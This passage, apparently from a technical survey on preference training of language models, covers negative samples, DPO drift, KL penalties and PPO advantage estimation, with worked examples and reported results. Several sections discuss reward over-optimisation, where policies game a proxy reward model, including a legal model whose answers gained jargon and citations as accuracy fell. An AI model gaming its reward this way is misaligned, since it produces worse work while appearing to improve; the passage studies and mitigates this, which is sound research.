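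Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, so their formula has the sampled token's probability as an extra factor. They argue that the analysis also applies to PPO and GRPO. In those methods, however, the importance ratio divides by the token's old probability, which cancels this factor on fresh samples, so the formula understates the push on rare tokens.

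Training on negative samples alone can only shift probability towards responses the model was already likely to give, so success depends on how well the model already performs in the subject. Zhu and colleagues trained two models, both from the Qwen family, which is strong in mathematics. One of them, Qwen3-4B, scored 94.0% on MATH in a single attempt when trained on negatives alone and 93.9% when trained with GRPO.

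*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about negatives. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO, the share of AIME 2025 problems it solved within 128 attempts did not rise steadily. The paper attributes this to the squeezing effect, particularly from negative samples with very low likelihood. But the GRPO runs used positive and negative samples together, so the results don't show which kind reduced diversity. Zhu and colleagues separated the two and found that diversity fell much more with positive samples. Low-likelihood negatives may still squeeze probability in GRPO, but the lack of steady improvement at 128 attempts is not specific evidence that they do.

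### What single updates leave out

Much of the theory about negative samples analyzes a single training step from one state of the model. In a full run, later steps can reverse the effect of an earlier one. For example, if pushing down one of three tokens also lowers the probability of another, the next positive sample of that other token can restore it. Wang and colleagues accept the one-step analysis but argue that it can mislead when used to describe a full run of DPO or PPO training.

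Their method, endpoint probing, works backwards from the finished model. They let it answer held-out prompts and treat these answers as the endpoints of training. For each earlier checkpoint, they compute the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$, the average negative log-probability of those answers, and compare its gradient with that of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\delta=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}.$$

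A positive $\delta$ means that a small training step would make the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the positive and negative parts of the loss can each have their own $\delta$ at the same checkpoint. Tracking likelihoods alone can't separate the two parts. For both DPO and PPO, the scores agreed almost perfectly with the actual effects of single steps.

Wang and colleagues first tested a method that uses only negatives to make a model forget information. Its score stayed positive throughout, so negative samples can steer a model consistently on their own. In DPO, the rejected half of the loss first opposed and later supported the final answers to prompts from another dataset, while the chosen half did the reverse. Removing either half while it opposed those answers lowered the model's win rate, so a negative score does not indicate that a part of the loss is harmful.

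PPO and GRPO showed a steadier pattern. The researchers used PPO to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on general instructions, and GRPO to train a Gemma 4 model to call software functions. In all three models, positive samples moved the model towards its final answers and negative samples moved it away. The two effects nearly cancelled, though in PPO the negative effect was slightly larger. Wang and colleagues interpret this as negatives keeping alternatives open, but acknowledge that the scores don't show whether those alternatives were better. Their interpretation fits the high entropy that Zhu and colleagues saw with negatives alone.

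The rise from −113 to −63 that Ren and Sutherland measured over a whole DPO run still stands, but these findings cast doubt on attributing it to the rejected responses. The chosen half of the loss was active throughout and can also make a distribution more peaked. Endpoint probing could help settle this if researchers used the greedy tokens from that experiment as the target and scored the two halves of the loss separately.

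## Responses the preference data never covered: reward-model error and the KL penalty

Both families can favour a response that the preference data never covered. In RLHF, the reward model may score it too highly, and PPO then makes it more likely. In DPO, its probability can rise without increasing the loss.

### How PPO comes to favour an overrated response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the RLHF route with three responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the third response has this feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table gives the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for three values of $\beta$.

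| Policy | Probability of the third response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.03$ | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.01$ | Above 0.99 | 0.40 |

The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, so mild optimisation improves the policy. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moves to the overrated response, and average quality falls below its starting level.

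The less likely a response is under the reference policy, the larger the reward-model error needed for the optimal policy to favor it. At $\beta=0.1$, a response with a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ would have to score about 2.7 more than a common one for the optimal policy to make the two equally likely. PPO would also have to sample the response before reinforcing it, although it can reach it gradually by first reinforcing similar, likelier responses.

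### The subset theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can produce are a proper subset of those DPO can produce. They define PPO's policies as the exact optima of the KL-penalised objective, one for each reward model that fits the preference data as well as possible, and DPO's policies as all those that minimise the DPO loss.

The proof that every PPO policy is also a DPO policy starts with the reward that any policy $\pi$ defines, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reward-model loss of this reward equals the policy's DPO loss, so the DPO loss can't go below the lowest reward-model loss. If a reward model reaches this lowest loss, the reward defined by its optimal policy differs from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels in every comparison, so the policy has the lowest possible DPO loss.

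To show that DPO has further solutions, Xu and colleagues use one prompt with three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with minimal DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities of $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$, even if $a$ is only 0.1 and the unjudged $y_3$ has the other 0.9. PPO's optimal policy rescales the reference model's probabilities, so $y_3$ keeps its reference probability of zero.

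### How much of the counterexample survives in a real model

The counterexample requires the reference model to give $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax over finite logits never does. If the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.01 instead, the policy with 0.9 on $y_3$ still has minimal DPO loss. But the reward defined by that policy also fits the preference data perfectly, because no pair contains $y_3$, and PPO's optimal policy for that reward is the same policy. When every response has nonzero reference probability and the reward model can represent any function, the policies that minimize DPO loss are the same as the policies that are optimal under PPO for some reward that fits the data perfectly, apart from limiting cases with infinite rewards. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO is safer for real language models.

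Training also doesn't necessarily reach every policy that minimises the loss. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if the reference model gives an uncovered response zero probability, DPO training keeps it at zero. This is compatible with the subset theorem, which describes all minimisers of the loss, whether or not training reaches them.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that the counterexample also needs noiseless labels, which imply an infinite difference in reward. But even with noisy labels, DPO can move probability to a response outside the data. If annotators prefer $y_1$ 75% of the time and $\beta=1$, DPO requires only that $y_1$ be three times as likely as $y_2$. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and a third response satisfy this, and so do 0.075, 0.025 and 0.9. *Preference learning made easy*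 (2025) shows that the same problem can occur when the reference model writes both responses in each pair. In its example, the DPO objective improves while the policy moves to a much worse third response.

The solution that training finds depends on the starting probabilities and on how the policy is built. In a policy with a separate logit for each response, DPO steps leave the uncovered response's logit unchanged. If the chosen, rejected and uncovered responses start with probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the uncovered response only loses probability, and training ends at the good solution. If they start at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the uncovered response first rises to about 0.105, because it gains some of the large probability that the rejected response loses. It falls again once the chosen response dominates. PPO can produce the same temporary rise, because a reward model that scored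 the uncovered response midway between the other two would lead it to the same probabilities.

Training a network with shared weights can also change the probabilities of responses that the preference data never covered. Xu and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. They used small neural networks for the policy and the reward model, and their preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO with a KL penalty kept their probabilities low and learned the best policy.

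This experiment shows that the drift can happen without any zero probabilities. A probability of 0.11 is close to the 0.125 of a uniform choice among eight responses, so these were ordinary responses that happened to be missing from the data. The task is tiny, and the experiment gives little evidence about responses that the policy would almost never write.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar drift in a recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They trained it on a preferred sequence and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

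Evidence from full-length responses is harder to interpret. *Rethinking DPO* takes the falling combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses as evidence that probability moved to uncovered ones. But two long responses may have a combined probability of only $10^{-30}$, so even reducing it to zero would free almost no probability for other responses. The inference requires that many similar responses also lost probability, which the paper considers likely but this measurement can't show.

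Moving probability to uncovered responses can also help, since the best response may be one that nobody has judged. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss has no explicit gradient that raises the probability of such a response, so that probability can rise only through generalisation. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The preference pairs covered 50 of them, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely.

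They then removed the shared features, so the data carried no information about the uncovered responses. The average probability of those responses still rose under DPO. With separate logits, plain gradient descent and a uniform start, this average can't rise, because the sum of the covered logits stays constant while they spread apart. The rise must come from something else in the run, such as the optimiser or the starting policy.

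### Sampled and implicit KL penalties

PPO's KL penalty can detect drift to an uncovered response because it is computed on the policy's own samples. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, where the third is uncovered, and the policy has drifted to 0.1, nearly zero and 0.9. Nine in ten samples are then the uncovered response, each with a log-ratio of 4.5. The KL divergence is about 3.9 nats, and the penalty pushes that response's probability back down.

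In the DPO loss, the chosen response's log-ratio is −1.6, so the response has lost probability, but no term depends on where that probability went. A KL divergence term would, but it can't be estimated from the preference data, because the estimate requires samples from the policy and the data contain no example of the response that the policy now favours.

A sampled penalty still allows drift if the reward gain is large enough. At $\beta=0.1$, the drifted policy in this example is exactly what PPO should produce if the reward model scores the uncovered response 0.61 higher than the chosen one. PPO's penalty protects against small reward errors on unlikely responses, and the protection weakens as $\beta$ shrinks.

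Song and colleagues used a method called HyPO to test directly whether sampling helps. HyPO keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels or reward model. The table shows the results on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
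| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. The gain in win rate is clear for the larger model but less than two standard deviations for the smaller one. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the same task, so the sampled penalty probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

### Coverage conditions

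Song and colleagues also give a theoretical account based on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more likely a policy is to produce a response than the reference model is. They assume that the reference model generated the responses in the preference data. Global coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy and response. Local coverage requires a limit, $C_{\text{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

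Suppose that the learned reward, whether explicit or implied by a DPO policy, has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. Write $J$ for the KL-penalised objective with the true reward. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The RLHF result also assumes that every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage within that distance is enough. Song and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that practitioners commonly clip or normalise rewards, and they acknowledge that without this assumption their negative example for DPO would also defeat RLHF. The reward implied by a DPO policy has no such natural limit.

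In that example, the reference model gives a third response zero probability, and a DPO policy slightly underestimates the rewards of the other two. If both errors are 0.05 and $\beta=0.1$, those two responses get only $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of the total probability. The other 39% goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite and $J$ minus infinity, although the implied reward is accurate to within 0.05 wherever there are data. If the third response had a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ instead of zero, it would add about 10 nats to the divergence, which is finite but still a serious failure.

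Neither bound is much help in estimating the size of the problem in a language model. $C_{\text{glo}}$ must cover policies that always write the same response, whichever response that is, so it must be at least $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every response. For a 100-token response, that can easily be $10^{30}$. The RLHF bound can also be loose. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it allows a KL divergence of up to 20 nats, which is enough to put all the probability on a response that the reference model writes once in 500 million samples. If the reward model's errors are bounded, the analysis supports an advantage for sampled regularisation, but it doesn't estimate the size of that advantage.

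### Over-optimisation in both families

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how large reward-model errors become in practice. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses that it had labelled. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

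With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a'-b'd),$$

where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are fitted constants. According to the PPO formula, the whole gain is lost when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

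Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty, so adding it had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result fits the three-response examples, in which the penalty limits how far the policy moves but can't correct the reward model's scores.

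An imperfect reward model does not necessarily make the gold score decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model whose score is the true reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly. Independent, well-behaved noise would only slow the improvement, according to Gao and colleagues' analysis. A falling gold score therefore suggests that the reward model's errors are worse on the responses the policy moves to.

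DPO has no separate reward model, but its policies deteriorate in a similar way. Rafailov, Chittepu and their co-workers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted them well. With weak regularisation, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Win rates declined less with IPO than with the other two methods, and almost not at all with the largest model.

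For DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy on preference pairs hardly predicted the win rate. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the two can differ because accuracy depends only on the ratio between the likelihoods of the responses in a pair, and likelihood displacement can lower both likelihoods.

Recent experiments show that over-optimisation persists with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it in models trained by reinforcement learning on scores for meeting written criteria. In a medical task, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy had climbed to 72%, but the gold score had fallen. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

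*Better Call Reward* (2026) reported a much earlier decline in a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007. GRPO implementations usually log an average per token. If this one did, the divergence over a 300-token answer would have been about 2 nats. Even so, a small logged KL divergence evidently didn't ensure that the model was still improving. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

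To cover some of the responses that the preference data missed, developers can collect new judgements on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings smaller gains.

### When a separate reward model helps

If a reward model can fail on unfamiliar responses just as a DPO policy can, it isn't obvious why training one should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards, the policy class contains the best policy, and both methods optimise exactly. Sampling more responses also adds no new human judgements, since all of the reward model's information about preferences comes from the original data.

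Yet in their summarisation experiments, online DPO produced better summaries than offline DPO with the same loss, settings and number of gradient steps. They trained a reward model and the offline DPO policy from the same starting model on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, they used the reward model to pick each new pair from 25 of the policy's own responses. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO.

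Swamy and colleagues argue that regularisation can't be the whole explanation, because both versions used the same regulariser. They prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model generalises better from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that suit a simple reward. In support of this, ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than the rewards implied by DPO policies, and were better at picking the best of $N$ new responses. A reward model much smaller than the policy performed almost as well as one of the same size.

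If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. With two-word summaries, online DPO improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. With ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, as the reward, it brought no improvement. Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so the preference data cover them better. And a reward model that isn't given the human summary has little basis for predicting ROUGE-L, so its labels may have been poor.

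*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) works out which method performs better when the models can't represent everything they need to. The table assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
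| Policy network can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is the main limitation, because a poor reward model discards information that DPO could have used. RLHF does better when the policy network is too limited, because it can still learn the correct reward and find the best policy available, while DPO fits the preference labels and may settle on a worse policy. Online DPO still does worse than RLHF in this case, even with a specially designed sampling method. If both models are limited but can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

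A DPO policy is also harder to learn than a reward model, because it has to encode how good the possible continuations are at every token, while a reward model only scores finished responses. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token responses, in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. They prove that with $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the DPO rate is about 14 times the reward model's, ignoring constants.

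The practical benefit is smaller than the proof suggests. The faster rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which in general takes a lot of computation. For an estimator that takes less computation, the guarantee is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, and with that much data this weaker guarantee is no better than DPO's $d/n$.

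Shi and colleagues tested the predictions with GPT-2 Large on a safety dataset, treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weakened policy and an accurate reward, while online DPO did better with a full policy and the weakened reward model. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. In separate runs on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, ordinary reward models learned preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

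## Noisy advantages and the value baseline in PPO

The sign of a token's advantage determines whether PPO raises or lowers that token's probability, so an error in the score or the baseline can turn a good response into a negative sample.

### From one score to an advantage for every token

A reward model usually scores only finished responses, but PPO needs an advantage for every token. PPO computes these advantages using a value network, which predicts the final score $V(s_t)$ from $s_t$, the prompt plus all tokens before token $t$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $V(s_t)$ estimates the probability that the response will end up correct.

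Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), PPO's usual method, combines these predictions with the reward:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The residual $\delta_t$ is the reward at token $t$ plus the change in the prediction across that token. $T$ is the position of the last token, after which the prediction is set to zero. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later residuals. With $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the token's own residual. With $\lambda=1$ and a single reward $R$ at the end, the intermediate predictions cancel and $\hat A_t=R-V(s_t)$.

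Suppose a response in three steps reaches a wrong answer and earns 0. The first step is sound and the second contains the mistake.

| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value before the step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | −0.47 | −0.60 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda=1$, PPO lowers the probability of the sound first step because of a later mistake, making the step a false negative. This error comes from variance. If the predictions are accurate, 60% of continuations after the first step succeed and give it an advantage of +0.5, while 40% fail and give it −0.5. The average is the correct +0.1, but a single sample has the wrong sign 40% of the time.

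With $\lambda=0$, the first step gets +0.1 every time, provided the predictions are accurate. If the network wrongly predicted 0.4 after the first step instead of 0.6, the advantage would be −0.1 in every sample, and more samples wouldn't correct this bias. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 trade variance for bias. In long responses, the advantage estimate depends heavily on the network even with $\lambda=0.95$, because a residual 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.006.

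GRPO uses a group's mean reward as the baseline instead. If one of four responses is correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.

### What a baseline changes on fresh samples

A baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response adds nothing to the expected gradient:

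$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$
$$=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The same argument works for each token, because the value network makes its prediction before the policy picks the token.

The benefit is lower variance. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and their scores are 11 and 10. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the better response's logit is 0.5 when the policy samples that response and −0.5 when it samples the other. The table shows the push on that logit for four baselines.

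| Baseline | Push after sampling the better response | Push after sampling the worse response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 13 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Without a baseline, it takes 441 samples for the standard error of the average to become as small as the average itself. A baseline of 8 reduces this to 25, and with the exact mean as the baseline, every sample equals the average.

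A baseline of 13 makes both responses negative samples and a baseline of 8 makes neither negative, but the average update is the same. This holds only when the current policy generates the samples, so on old data the baseline changes the average update.

GRPO's group mean breaks the rule slightly because it includes the reward it is subtracted from. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, which shrinks it by a quarter for a group of four.

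### How errors reach the update

Noise can enter at several points, with different effects on the average update over fresh samples.

| Source of noise | Effect on the average update |
|---|---|
| Reward errors that are independent of the response's content | Smaller, in the same direction unless errors are very frequent |
| Reward errors that favour certain kinds of response | Wrong direction for those responses |
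| Value-network errors, $\lambda=1$ | None, but more variance |
| Value-network errors, $\lambda<1$ | Bias, which grows as $\lambda$ falls |
| One score for every token | None, but more variance |
| Small groups in GRPO | Slightly smaller, with much more variance |

A reward model does most harm when its error is large enough to change an advantage's sign. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate how easily that could happen for each response. Most reward models compute a vector of features $h$ from the response and multiply it by the weights of a final layer. For response $j$ in a group, the smallest change in those weights that would flip its advantage $A_j$ has size

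$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. An advantage close to zero flips easily, particularly if the response has unusual features. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, an advantage of −0.2 and a feature distance of 2, $\Delta_j$ is 0.1 and the advantage shrinks to −0.1. For a response with $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$ the factor is negative, so the update reverses.

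SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most summarisation and instruction-following settings, as judged by a separate gold reward model. However, $\Delta_j$ measures how sensitive a sign is to the reward model's weights, not whether the sign is correct. A response can therefore have a large $\Delta_j$ even when the reward model is confidently wrong about it.

Spreading one score over every token creates false negatives even when the score is right. Liu and Chen point out that using the final outcome to update every token is unbiased in itself but gives a very noisy estimate of what each token contributed. The reverse error also happens when a correct final answer reinforces faulty earlier steps.

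A value network does not necessarily remove this problem. With $\lambda=1$ and rewards of 0 or 1, every token in a failed response has an advantage of $-V(s_t)$, which is never positive, however accurate the network is. The tokens before the mistake get the largest penalties because the predicted value is still high at that point. Other samples correct this on average. PPO can directly give a sound step in a failed response a positive advantage only if $\lambda<1$ and the network accurately predicts changes in value.

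In a small group, an error in one reward changes every advantage. In the example of four responses with one correct, if a checker wrongly rejects the correct response, all four rewards are 0 and the group gives no gradient. If the checker instead wrongly accepts an incorrect response, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1 and the correct one's falls from 1.73 to 1. A group can also give no gradient when the checker makes no errors. If a policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, 32% of groups of four contain no correct response.

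### How accurate value networks are in long reasoning

One way to check a value network is to stop a response partway, let the policy finish it many times, and count how often it succeeds. VinePPO (2024) used such continuations to estimate values during training. According to *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), this improved the assignment of credit to individual steps, but the extra sampling takes a lot of compute as responses get longer.

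Work in 2025 tried to repair the value network instead. Developers had commonly initialized it from a trained reward model, since both output a single number. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that on tasks needing long reasoning, models trained this way got worse from the start and their responses became much shorter. A reward model learns to judge complete responses, but a value network has to predict the outcome of unfinished ones. *VAPO* (2025) therefore trains the value network first, on responses from a fixed policy, until its predictions are reasonably good. Both papers also use separate values of $\lambda$ for the value network and the policy. The earlier paper sets $\lambda$ to 1 for the value network's training targets, so that the final reward reaches early tokens undiminished, and to 0.95 for the policy's advantages, to limit variance. VAPO keeps the 1 but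 adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the response.

Later studies suggest that value networks still miss most of what happens within a response. *SPPO* (2026) plotted the predictions for correct and incorrect responses to ten randomly chosen problems, and the two sets were hard to tell apart until the last few tokens. Li and colleagues trained a value network alongside Qwen3-4B-Base and compared its predictions with the success rates they got by repeatedly continuing a response from each step. The success rates often jumped between neighbouring steps, while the predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the other way.

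They attribute part of this flatness to the training loss. Every position in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$, so with $v_t$ for the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ for the average prediction,

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The second term penalises any variation within the response. The identity is correct, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the squared error, averaged over all the responses that could follow a given prefix, is still lowest when the prediction equals the true probability of success. The penalty matters because most long prefixes appear only once in training, so the network is rarely trained on different outcomes for the same prefix.

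Li and colleagues add a second cause. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so they produce nearly identical updates. To address this, they apply the value loss to only three well-separated positions per response. This reduced the squared error by 36% when responses were 30% complete, 11% at 60%, and 21% at 90%, and produced better policies.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the value network correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a response. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, about as often as a coin toss. In one response, the false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the network predicted a 4-point rise.

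The continuation-based estimates are noisy, so even a perfect network would score below 100%. This noise explains little of the result, because a standard network trained on a fixed policy still scored only 51.2% when they kept just the clearer changes. Their alternative network predicts by adding up a contribution from each token on a log-odds scale. It scored 53.9% on the same test, and PPO with this network gained 7.0 points in mathematics on Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 on Qwen3-8B-Base. These gains are large for a network that is still wrong almost half the time, which suggests that it also helps in some other way.

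These measurements weaken Liu and Chen's claim that PPO is less likely than GRPO to penalise useful tokens heavily. If the value network's predictions hardly change within a response, PPO with $\lambda=1$ gives every token nearly the same advantage, much as GRPO does. The network can still be useful as a baseline for the whole response, since it learns to distinguish responses that succeed from those that fail.

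### What normalisation and clipping can repair

Many PPO implementations normalise advantages by subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The subtraction acts as a second baseline. If a value network predicts 0.3 too much everywhere and $\lambda=1$, all advantages are 0.3 too low, and subtracting the mean corrects them. The division keeps the update size independent of the reward scale. Neither step can correct an error that differs from token to token, because normalisation preserves the order of the advantages.

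In a small group, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can magnify noise. If a reward model scores four responses at 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO's normalised advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The highest and lowest responses get full-sized updates in opposite directions, even if the reward model's typical error is much larger than 0.01.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues showed how much such details mattered in PPO. They started from a baseline with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved within five attempts on APPS and within 1,000 on CodeContest. For HH-RLHF, a dialogue task, it gives scores from a reward model that was not used in training.

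| Version | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | CodeContest | HH-RLHF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 0.718 |

Baseline PPO lost more than half of the model's ability on introductory problems, and normalisation restored almost all of it. The rewards on APPS came from unit tests, so errors in a learned reward model can't have caused the loss. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and with rewards this large, an inaccurate value network can produce very large advantages. Larger batches average out more of the noise; for example, using four times as many independent samples halves the random error in the gradient.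 The third change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, which loosens the KL penalty but does not reduce noise in the advantages. On the dialogue task, all three changes together made little difference.

Ratio clipping limits how far PPO moves on a false negative within one batch, but it can't detect false negatives. The next batch may well reverse the damage if the errors are random, but if the same token's advantage is wrongly negative every time, its probability falls further with each batch.

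Another approach is to limit the advantage and the ratio together. Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, propose advantage clipped policy optimisation (ACPO), whose objective for each token is

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t\hat A_t,\,-\alpha,\,\alpha).$$

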